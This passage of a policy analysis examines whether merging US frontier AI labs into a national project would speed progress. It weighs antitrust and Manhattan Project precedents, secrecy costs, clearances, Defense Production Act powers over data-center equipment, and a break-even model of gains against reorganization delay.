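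An American antitrust case suggests that spreading knowledge without a merger can increase innovation. In 1956 the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. There were 7,820 of them, including those on the transistor. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other companies' citations of these patents rose by 17% in the first five years, compared with citations of similar patents. Citations rose by 32% among startups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, where Bell still controlled the main customers.

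A government could try the same with AI by making the labs license their methods to one another. This would end some duplicated work while keeping the labs under separate management. In Japan's VLSI project, companies similarly shared tools and competed on products. But Bell's inventions were already described in patents, whereas AI methods are mostly trade secrets, so officials could not easily tell whether a lab had disclosed everything. Labs would also have less reason to look for new methods if they had to share them with competitors.

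The government broke up Bell in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that patents in Bell's fields then rose by 19% compared with similar fields, and covered about 9% more subfields. Bell's successor companies filed 24% fewer patents but produced no fewer top inventions. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that oil-related patents rose by 15% after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

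Such cases are imperfect evidence because courts and companies often see a breakup coming and prepare for it. Duke University's *Competition and Innovation* (2022) explains that the Allies' breakup of the German chemical company IG Farben after the Second World War is cleaner evidence, because outsiders imposed it and the company did not expect it. In the technologies where the breakup reduced concentration, patenting rose strongly, mainly among German firms that had never belonged to IG Farben.

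Bell and Standard Oil had been keeping competitors out of their markets, so part of the gain came from letting those competitors back in. These cases are therefore weak evidence about merging labs that already compete freely. They are more relevant to a national project that also took the country's AI chips, because startups could not then test their ideas.

Google's merger of its two AI laboratories is the closest precedent for combining AI researchers. In April 2023 it joined Google Brain with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The two groups had built separate software and often worked on similar problems. Google released Gemini, the merged group's first big model, that December, and by 2025 its models were competing for first place on many tests. The merger clearly did not cripple Google, but the two labs already shared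 an owner and chips, and they had begun Gemini together before they merged. Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### What secrecy costs

A national project would want to keep its methods from China, and that secrecy could slow outside research as well as theft. The best measurement of this effect comes from the economist Daniel Gross, who co-wrote *America, Jump-Started*. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered that about 11,200 patent applications be kept secret, roughly one in 25. Inventors could offer their ideas to the government but faced up to two years in prison if they disclosed them to anyone else without permission. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on 30 November 1945.

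Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, first compared how companies' patenting changed after the war, depending on the share of their wartime applications that had been made secret. After adjusting for prewar differences, a company whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was about 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1951–55 than a company with almost none made secret. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. The effect was largest for small companies. Companies with wartime research contracts showed no clear effect, perhaps because the government was a customer and they could ask permission to share their inventions with suppliers.

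Because the orders ended together, an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference, comparing secret patents with others from the same field and year. Among companies without research contracts, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference was clearest in patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterward, and then faded. So secrecy seems to have delayed the work that would have built on these inventions rather than prevented it.

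Secrecy also kept products off the market. Du Pont's sales catalogs for 1944 and 1946 contained about 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret ones. The secrecy orders did protect the inventions, since words from secret patents became more common in books only after the orders ended.

Gross could not measure how secrecy orders affected American invention as a whole, because the fields with the most orders were growing quickly both before and after the war. Some companies may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945.

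The staff of a national AI project would be in a similar position to the wartime contractors, who suffered least. Universities, startups and other outsiders would bear most of the losses, and the project would suffer later, when it had fewer outside ideas to borrow. These losses may be smaller for AI than they were in 1940, since frontier developers already publish little about their best methods.

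Secrecy inside the merged project would do more harm. On the Manhattan Project, Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required, but Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos and largely got it. If security officers stopped OpenAI's former staff from seeing what Google's had tried, the merged team would keep repeating each other's experiments and lose the main benefit of the merger.

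### Clearances, citizenship and pay

If the project classified its work, its researchers would need security clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of the background checks, took about eight months on average to process a new Top Secret clearance in 2025. The project could reduce the delay by granting interim clearances or letting people work in their old offices while they wait.

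Citizenship is a bigger obstacle, because normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance. Foreigners can get a limited authorization, but it does not cover Top Secret information. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures include university researchers, and many of those who graduated abroad have since become US citizens. There is no public figure for the share of foreigners at the frontier developers.

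If about half of the people with foreign degrees are not citizens, a citizens-only project would lose roughly 30% of its researchers. In the example where each lab already gets half the benefit of a merger, that loss would shrink the speedup from 41% to 6% with λ at 0.8, and from 21% to 5% with λ at 0.4. These estimates exclude researchers who would leave by choice.

A government that wanted speed would probably make exceptions for foreign researchers. Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, before he became an American citizen in July 1944. Such exceptions also carry a risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the implosion bomb.

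The government would also struggle to match the labs' pay. The main federal salary scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers who stayed on company payrolls would avoid the federal scale, but under cost-based contracts the government caps how much of each employee's pay it reimburses, and the cap was $671,000 in 2025. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and a company could pay anything above the cap from its own revenue. Shares would be harder to replace, since researchers would have little reason to expect their value to rise once the state directed the company.

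No study has measured how many people would leave the AI labs after a merger, and petitions are a poor guide. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, but he returned within days and nearly all of them stayed. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. A merger might push more people to leave than a single contract did, but it would also remove the rival American labs they would otherwise join, whereas the drug inventors usually had somewhere else to go.

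### When AI does more of the research

Staff losses matter less if AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. All these figures come from the companies themselves, and Claude's share of the code does not measure its share of the discoveries.

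Suppose that AI systems do a quarter of the research work and 27.5% of the staff leave, as in the drug example. If people and AI systems can replace one another, the project loses

0.275 × 0.75 ≈ 21% of its research effort

If AI systems do three-quarters of the work, the project loses only 7%. It could then replace the missing people by running more copies of those systems on the merged labs' chips. But people still choose the research directions, so losing a few of the best could hurt the project more than these percentages suggest.

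AI systems that do research may also gain more from a merger than human researchers. Trammell points out that they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and presumably won't leave to start a competitor. He expects this to allow much larger teams, but not unlimited ones. Steps in a training run have to wait for earlier steps, so adding chips lets a project run more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any single experiment. Past a certain team size, extra AI researchers would mostly repeat one another's work until someone found a better way to coordinate them.

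If the project worked on classified systems and had to wait four months for approval of each new model, its AI research agents could only handle tasks half as long as the newest model could. The delay would slow research more as AI took over more of the work. The project could avoid it by training and using its models inside the same secure network, but the government would first have to secure the commercial data centers where OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips.

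Putting the labs under one management could also make the AIs that do research too alike. Trammell observes that copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models are trained differently and probably make somewhat different mistakes. A merged project could give every team access to all of them, which no lab has now. But its managers would be tempted to put its compute into a single successor, because training three frontier models costs far more than training one.

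## Can emergency powers get AI data centers built sooner?

A merged project would take over chips already running in existing data centers, but it would need new data centers to keep growing. The largest now draw about a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. A gigawatt can run enough of Nvidia's GB200 chips to match about 1.2 million H100s, a fifth of the computing power the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. US presidents have emergency powers over materials, factories and electricity, but each power applies to only some of the steps in building such a site.

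### The slowest steps

| Step | Typical time | Power that could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to years | Federal land, shorter environmental review |
| Construction | 1–3 years | Priority ratings for materials |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in northern Virginia | Emergency electricity orders, grid funding |
| Gas turbines | About 4 years | Priority ratings, production payments |
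| Large transformers | About 2.5 years | Priority ratings, production payments |
| Chips | About 6 months, if factories have capacity | Priority ratings |
| Memory for the chips | Makers sell out about a year ahead | Priority ratings |

The construction and chip times are 2025 estimates from Epoch AI. The utility Dominion Energy gave the seven-year figure to large customers in 2024. The turbine figure is a rough calculation from GE Vernova, the main American manufacturer, which ended 2025 with about 80 GW of orders and reservations and planned to make 20 GW a year. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Late that year, SK Hynix and Micron said they had already sold their 2026 output of the memory that AI chips use. These queues may have changed since.

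A developer can work on most of the steps at the same time, so the opening date depends on the slowest one. If construction takes 24 months, transformers take 30 and turbines take 48, and the developer orders everything on the first day, the site opens in month 48. Finishing the building six months early wouldn't change that. Getting the turbines in month 6, 42 months sooner, would move the opening up by only 18 months, because the transformers don't arrive until month 30.

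Developers have found ways around the queues. xAI completed the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI considers one to two years normal for a site of that size. The company moved into an empty factory and brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. That is harder at a larger scale. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1,500 megawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

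Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It suggests that a government willing to spend heavily could shorten the lead time, but has little evidence of how much time the extra money would save.

### Priority ratings

The Commerce Department's rules under the Defense Production Act set two priority ratings, DO and DX, and suppliers must fill DX orders first. Only the defense secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a program for DX. A supplier has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order. Suppliers must also pass the rating on when they buy parts, so a DX order for a turbine would give priority to the blades and castings inside it.

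In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the defense secretary give DX ratings to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", in the same report that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. This would help AI companies get ahead of other buyers. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had DX ratings, none of them would get ahead of the others, and a transformer maker with ten DX orders would still have to fill one of them last.

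More programs may soon compete for priority. *America Doubled Its Oil*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that an executive order of 8 September 2026 lets the Interior, Commerce and Energy departments each use certain priority powers independently. In October, Trump also invoked the Defense Production Act for oil (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Groves faced such competition on the Manhattan Project in 1943, when most of General Electric's orders already outranked his.

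Ratings are also much weaker abroad. The Act does not bind TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix's memory factories in South Korea. A rated order could make Nvidia, an American company, supply the government first from the chips it receives, but it couldn't make TSMC produce more of them.

### What one project gains and others lose

GE Vernova's approximate figures show what a rating does to a queue. With 80 GW of orders and an output of 20 GW a year, a new order for 1 GW of turbines would wait 48 months. Suppose a rating moves it up to month 6, because the turbines due before then are too close to completion to reassign. Then:

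- the project receives 1 GW of turbines 48 − 6 = 42 months sooner
- the 70 GW of orders due after month 6 each wait while the factory makes one extra gigawatt, which takes 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 months, or 18 days
- the total delay for other buyers is 70 × 0.6 = 42 gigawatt-months, exactly what the project gained

The project would waste much of this gain if its transformers didn't arrive until month 30, because the turbines would sit in storage for two years. It could instead ask for the turbines to be delivered in month 30. It would still open 18 months early, and it would delay only the 30 GW of orders due after that date.

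Larger orders delay other buyers longer. A national project that ordered 10 GW of turbines would delay them by six months. Some of those buyers would be utilities that need turbines to keep homes supplied, and others would be building AI data centers. If a third of the delayed turbines were meant for AI, a third of the gain to frontier AI would disappear. If the national project had already absorbed the other developers, some of the delayed sites would be its own.

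How much would the extra power be worth in AI progress? At OpenAI's rate of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the five largest developers used about 7 GW at the end of 2025. Suppose that frontier developers are using 20 GW when the new site opens, and that their compute is still growing fourfold a year. The gain in compute growth is then:

- for 1 GW, or 5% more compute: 12 × log 1.05 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.4 months
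- for 10 GW, or 50% more compute: 12 × log 1.5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 3.5 months

These gains last only until the sites would have opened anyway, and they require enough chips to fill the buildings. One rated data center would therefore hardly change the pace. To gain even a few months, a government would have to redirect a large share of the country's new electrical equipment to AI.

Bigger factories would help every buyer, but slowly. GE Vernova planned to raise its output to 24 GW a year by mid-2028. If that increase arrives two years into the example, the last order in the queue is delivered after 44 months instead of 48. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are also expanding, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). High demand led to these expansions, so government payments would help only if they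 added to them.

### Paying for production

Section 303 of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay for new production by buying equipment, promising to buy it later or helping to finance a factory. A promise to buy could matter to turbine and transformer makers, who risk having idle factories if the AI boom ends before they recover their costs.

On 20 April 2026 Trump signed several determinations that opened this route for energy. The one on the grid, Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), covers transformers, power lines, substations, circuit breakers and the special steel used in transformers. In it Trump found, as the law requires, that the equipment is essential to national defense, that industry cannot supply it in time without help, and that federal money is the most practical remedy. He then used the energy emergency he had declared in January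 2025 to waive the usual requirements of section 303. Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) is a similar determination for large energy projects.

Neither determination put a priority rating on anything. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* that the determinations don't require companies to do anything. The Energy Department had not yet named projects or funding when they came out, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

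Congress has appropriated $1 billion for energy projects under the Act. In June the department said it would spend up to half of that on coal, with $425 million for power plants and $75 million for an export terminal (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*, 2026). Only the power plants could supply data centers. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the payments an abuse of emergency authority, Utility Dive reports.

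The first grid funding was much smaller. In October the department announced up to $50 million to replace wires and monitor power lines in Virginia and West Virginia (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). It expects the work to add 290 MW of capacity one to four years sooner than ordinary upgrades would. The location is useful because Virginia has more data centers than any other state. But 290 MW is less than a third of what a one-gigawatt site needs, and the project will take 48 months.

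The department was turning to this money because an older infrastructure grant was running out, according to Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*. Ordinary grants had paid for far more. T&D World's *DOE's $5.25B ‘SPARK’ Grid Initiative Selects 31 U.S. Projects* describes $1.9 billion in federal grants for upgrades that officials expect to add 23 GW:

- ordinary grants: $1.9 billion ÷ 23 GW ≈ $83 million per gigawatt
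- Virginia and West Virginia project: $50 million ÷ 0.29 GW ≈ $172 million per gigawatt

The department made both forecasts itself and may not have counted capacity the same way in each. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that emergency money buys capacity more cheaply.

Money for factories takes even longer to have an effect. On 30 October the department offered $237 million to refurbish grid equipment and make more of its parts in the United States. It expects to make the awards in September 2027, according to Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026). Parts manufacturers can then take up to a year to prepare and three more to scale up, so some of the new production may not reach full volume until 2031.

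A crash program could move faster by choosing manufacturers itself, as Groves did, and by spending more. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress gave the Act's production fund $4.4 billion in the six fiscal years to 2025, up from $952 million in the previous ten. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about $2 billion a day in 2026.

### Emergency electricity orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order power plants to run, or grid companies to deliver electricity, during a war or an emergency. The department can act without notice or a hearing. If following an order makes a company break environmental law, the company is protected from liability, but such an order expires within 90 days unless the department renews it.

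Officials used to save this power for storms, heat waves and similar crises. They issued 21 orders between 1977 and 2024 and then 61 in about two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. In April 2025, Trump told the Energy Department to speed up the process. The following month, the department ordered J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant due to close a week later, to stay available. Campbell can produce 1,560 MW, more than enough for a one-gigawatt data center.

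Keeping an old plant open is one of the few ways to get a gigawatt of power without waiting for new turbines. But the federal appeals court in Washington has since struck down the Campbell order. The judges held that an emergency needs an immediate federal response, and that the department must first find that the state won't act in time. The department had argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years, but the judges rejected this because states and grid operators handle that kind of problem through ordinary planning.

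A national AI project would face the same objection, because its need for power would last for years and officials would know about it well in advance. The government could still argue that there is an emergency, since the court accepted that a future danger can count as one if only immediate action would prevent it. The judges also warned that such orders distort electricity prices and may discourage companies from building new plants. An order that frees up a gigawatt this year could therefore leave the grid with less power later.

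Officials have also used emergency orders that can take data centers off the grid. On 12 October 2026 the department let PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, direct data centers and other large customers to switch to backup generators if necessary. It had made a similar request during a July heat wave (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). The October order lasted only until the 16th, and PJM said its alert for the 13th and 14th did not require customers to do anything (The National, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026).

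A data center with working generators would lose little or no computing time under such an order. Longer or more frequent orders would be harder to manage, because most backup generators burn diesel and are meant for short outages.

The same arrangement could speed up construction if developers agreed to it in advance. Grid planners have to prepare for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that promises to stop drawing power from the grid during those hours needs fewer new power plants and lines. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year. That is a theoretical limit, since it leaves out many local grid bottlenecks, but even a tenth of it would power seven one-gigawatt sites without requiring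 turbines.

### Federal land and environmental review

The government owns large sites that already have power lines, roads and guards. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of them for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department had earlier set a goal of having data centers running on its land by the end of 2027. Using federal land can save a developer months of buying property and dealing with neighbors' objections, but it does not speed up the delivery of turbines or transformers.

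Using federal land can even add a step, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires a review when a federal agency builds, funds or permits a project. A government data center would normally need this review, but a company building on private land with private money often doesn't. Epoch AI cites an average of about four and a half years for reviews between 2010 and 2018. Congress set deadlines of one or two years in 2023, depending on the type of review, and in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to find or create exemptions for large data centers. For a national project, these exemptions would mostly remove a delay caused by the government's own involvement.

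Air-pollution permits are a more common obstacle for private sites, because a data center that makes its own electricity needs one for its turbines. State and local agencies issue most of these permits. In Memphis, xAI ran turbines at Colossus before it had a permit, so civil rights and environmental groups threatened to sue. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025.

### When governments hold up construction

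On 26 August 2026 Trump restricted some of the equipment whose supply he had tried to increase in April. His order declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment, which he said could contain hidden ways for foreign governments to interfere with it. The official text, Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), is numbered Executive Order 14421, though some law firms call it 14420.

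The August order lets the energy secretary block a purchase only after finding that the equipment has ties to a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses a security risk. China clearly falls within that definition, and Chinese manufacturers dominate the American market for some grid equipment, including batteries and inverters, according to National Law Review. The secretary can add other countries or companies, so purchases from allies could also be blocked.

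The restrictions could affect almost every electrical part of a data center project. They cover large transformers, turbines, batteries, backup generators and the systems that keep computers running when the power fails. They also apply to purchases that began after the order under contracts signed before it. The secretary must consider whether secure replacements are available before ordering anyone to remove installed equipment, but doesn't have to do so before blocking a new purchase.

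Rules are due by 24 December 2026, though the department may be able to block purchases before then, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*. Until the rules are issued, uncertainty could slow projects, because a lender may hesitate to finance a site whose transformers could become illegal to install. The law firm Pillsbury has advised developers to revise their contracts to settle who pays for delays and substitutions. A similar order in 2020 led to only one ban, on certain Chinese equipment serving important defense sites, and the Biden administration revoked it within months. Officials may apply the new order narrowly too, but if they apply it broadly, it will lengthen queues for equipment that American factories already cannot supply fast enough.

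State governments can stop projects too. In the summer of 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers in New York. War on the Rocks' *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* explains that she wanted to protect residents from paying for power lines that data centers might never use. The concern is reasonable, because developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project before choosing a site. In PJM's region, an independent monitor estimated that data centers accounted for about $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of securing power supplies for 2027–28, with most of the $6.5 billion due to data centers that did not yet exist.

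Texas has instead attached conditions through a 2025 law that requires large new users to disclose duplicate requests for a connection and allows the grid operator to cut their power in an emergency. Disclosure could speed up serious projects by clearing speculative ones out of the queue. A moratorium in a single state mainly moves construction elsewhere, but similar bans in Texas and Virginia would be much harder to avoid.

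### Which powers require ownership?

The government can use all of these powers to help a private company. Under Operation Warp Speed, it put priority ratings on supplies for vaccine makers it didn't own. The Defense Production Act requires a link to national defense, but it defines that term to include energy production and construction, so a power plant for a private data center could qualify. Companies can lease federal land, and the July 2025 exemptions were written for private projects.

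Government ownership would help most against local opposition. Federal buildings generally don't need local zoning approval, and the government can force owners to sell land for public use, as the Army did at Oak Ridge and Hanford. A federal data center would still have to meet clean-air rules and get a connection from a state-regulated utility.

If the government controlled the AI developers, whether or not it owned them, officials could move equipment that has already been delivered from one company to another. If Meta had turbines in storage and OpenAI had a finished building without power, a merged project could move the turbines to the building within weeks. Separate companies would have to negotiate a sale, and Meta might prefer to keep its rival waiting. Such transfers could save far more time than a better place in the queue for new turbines, but only while one company has idle equipment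 that another needs, and nobody has published a count of such cases.

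## Would the gains outweigh the drag?

Merging the labs would give a national project more computing power than any single lab has now, but reorganization, purchasing rules and security would slow it down. Most writers stress one effect or the other, and hardly any estimate the size of both.

### Who expects a surge

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and doesn't think formal nationalization is necessary. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. His model for the speed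 of these changes is the spring of 2020, when Congress went from ignoring the pandemic to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks.

The obvious objection is that Congress can approve a trillion dollars in a week, but the money can't buy chips that haven't been made. However, Aschenbrenner wants a government project mainly for security, not speed. He believes that China can currently steal the labs' methods and models, so any private progress is also China's. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) raises the same concern and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. But it also warns, after a year of research, that a national project would not be easy to set up and secure.

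Aschenbrenner admits that the government will probably be "incredibly late and hamfisted". After Einstein wrote to warn Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full-scale effort did not start until that December. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought official sluggishness delayed the bomb by at least a year. A late start would slow AI less, because OpenAI and Google would keep training models while officials hesitated, whereas hardly anyone else was building a bomb in America in 1940.

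Berg and Ho estimated the two-year gain in computing power by assuming that investors and politicians would fully support the project. That assumption leaves out most of the drag, but they were estimating what was physically possible, not what a government would manage. They also note that a national project might begin during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia might be unable to supply the chips the government needed.

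### Who expects a drag

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that government control would slow AI down. Competing firms in a market discover which ideas work, he says, whereas officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He applies this argument to both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. His examples of recent proposals include Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of each large AI company.

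Thierer's argument is strongest against a merger. The drug companies' record and the breakup of Bell suggest that fewer competitors can mean fewer discoveries. The argument is weaker against passive stakes, because an official with no vote can't choose anyone's research. Thierer could reply that a government with shares will be tempted to use its influence. But the government successfully pressured Nvidia's directors in November without owning a stake, so preventing it from owning shares would not stop it from influencing company boards.

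Another objection is that the government doesn't need to control the industry. Electricity, steel and computing are essential to modern war, yet private companies produce most of them. The Air Force protects a stealth bomber by keeping the design and a few final production steps secret, while the materials and ordinary parts come from an open economy. If AI is similar, the Pentagon can buy commercial models and keep only its own data, tools and applications secret.

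How far the comparison holds depends on how much work it takes to turn a frontier model into a useful weapon. Unlike a power station, a model can be copied onto a disk, so a thief gets most of what cost billions of dollars to make and needs only chips to run it. If adapting a model to military use takes little effort, the model itself is the secret worth guarding. Even then, the government could help several companies guard their models. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, argue that heavy government involvement need not lead to a single project, since the government could instead use defense contracts or public-private partnerships. They expect rising costs to reduce the number of AI projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money.

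Hadshar and Davidson think it is unclear whether centralizing would speed up American AI overall. They worry about bureaucracy and lost innovation, and also that China might respond to a merger by trying to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A blockade would cut off most of the new chips the project needed to grow. The best defense of their caution is that nobody has measured the losses nearly as well as the gain from pooling chips, which can be estimated at roughly six months to a year.

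*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is steering AI policy off course. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, made such a comparison in February 2025 when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The harm from a nuclear weapon follows directly from a president's decision to launch it, whereas any harm from an AI model comes after a company releases it, from what large numbers of users do with it. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving enormous power to individuals, whether presidents or the heads of AI companies.

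The differences between the bomb project and AI matter for speed too. The government started the bomb project and understood the science, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, whereas companies started the work on AI and employ most of the experts. The bomb project also had an obvious end, but AI development does not. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually as models improve.

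The Manhattan Project's methods don't depend on any of this. Priority ratings and parallel bets also worked for vaccines, but Operation Warp Speed used them without merging the vaccine companies, so their success is not an argument for a single project. A Lawfare article warns that trying to lock up knowledge about AGI would stifle American progress, and favors a large, open effort like the Apollo program.

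### When a sprint pays

These arguments mostly concern what governments are good at, whereas *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) considers what kind of problem AGI is. It argues that a crash program is worthwhile only during the "runway", the period after the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made, when the remaining work is mostly engineering.

Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as an example. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet divided the problem into tasks such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 the tasks were clear enough for thousands of people to work on them at once. Levin and Maas say that such a problem has a large "surface area". A problem with a small surface area needs a few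 people to have the right ideas in the right order, and hiring more people hardly helps.

They consider three possibilities for AGI:

- Researchers will reach the runway but have not done so yet. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely in 2020.
- They are already on it, perhaps because existing methods need only more computing power and data.
- There is no runway, because AGI will arrive through one last discovery that costs almost nothing to apply.

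In the third case, a giant project would gain little from its size, and merging the labs could leave fewer people looking independently for the discovery.

### Is frontier AI on the runway?

Levin and Maas list six signs that a sprint would work. Nobody appears to have applied them systematically to frontier AI in 2026, but the evidence is good enough for a rough attempt.

The clearest change is in how much people with inside knowledge are spending. In 2020 no AI lab had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that experts did not think AGI was within reach. In 2026 OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute alone. By the same reasoning, experts now think it is within reach. But developers can now earn large revenues from models that fall well short of AGI, so their spending is weaker evidence about AGI than it would have been in 2020. Confident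 backers can also be wrong, as Levin and Maas think DARPA was about the state of the field when it launched Strategic Computing in 1983.

Progress also depends heavily on capital, another of their signs, and more so now that AI systems do some of the research. A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof almost immediately, so developers can run huge numbers of practice tasks. Feedback from large training runs and the experiments that precede them is much slower, which also limits how much time a project can save by testing many ideas in parallel.

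Levin and Maas also wanted a "production function", a reliable estimate of how much performance a given amount of compute, data or training time would produce. Developers know that more compute helps, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so the relationship is too loose for a government to calculate how many chips AGI requires.

The most clearly missing sign is a list of subproblems that would add up to AGI if researchers solved them all. In 1943, Groves could say what was left to build, but no AI developer has published a comparable list. Frontier AI therefore seems to be on a runway toward better models of the current kind, but we still don't know whether that runway leads to AGI.

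Even if it does, the companies are already moving fast. Levin and Maas envisioned a budget like Apollo's, which they put at about $80 billion a year, and roughly 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. They assumed that only a few rich governments could afford this. Ten times OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of $50 billion would be $500 billion a year, about 1.6% of US GDP, or four times Apollo's share of GDP in its peak year. A government could raise that much but could not quickly turn it into chips, and merging the labs would provide only 3.5 times OpenAI's compute.

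### A break-even calculation

A simple formula can combine the gain with the drag. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and none of the writers above proposed it.

Measure progress in years at the private pace, so that after t years the companies would have made t years of progress. Suppose the project makes no progress for d years while it reorganizes. It then gains g years at once from the pooled chips, and afterward advances at s times the private pace. From then on,

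project's progress = g + s × (t − d)

When the reorganization ends, the project has made g years of progress and the companies would have made d. If s is below 1, the project is never ahead unless g is greater than d, because its position only gets worse after that. If it does start ahead, it stays there until

t = (g − s × d) ÷ (1 − s)

Berg and Ho's estimate of about one year for pooling the companies' chips corresponds to g = 1. With a delay of six months (d = 0.5):

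- at s = 0.8, the project stays ahead until (1 − 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 3 years after the takeover
- at s = 0.5, it stays ahead until (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 1.5 years

If the reorganization takes 18 months instead, the project is never ahead at either pace.

A one-year gain is generous, because the merged labs' chips may be worth only about six months of overall progress once improvements in methods are counted. With g = 0.5, a six-month reorganization uses up the whole gain. If the reorganization takes three months and s = 0.8, the project stays ahead until 1.5 years after the takeover.

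The later pace is harder to estimate. Suppose that the project's compute grows threefold a year when OpenAI's would have grown fourfold, and that methods triple in efficiency either way. Then

s = log (3 × 3) ÷ log (4 × 3) ≈ 0.88

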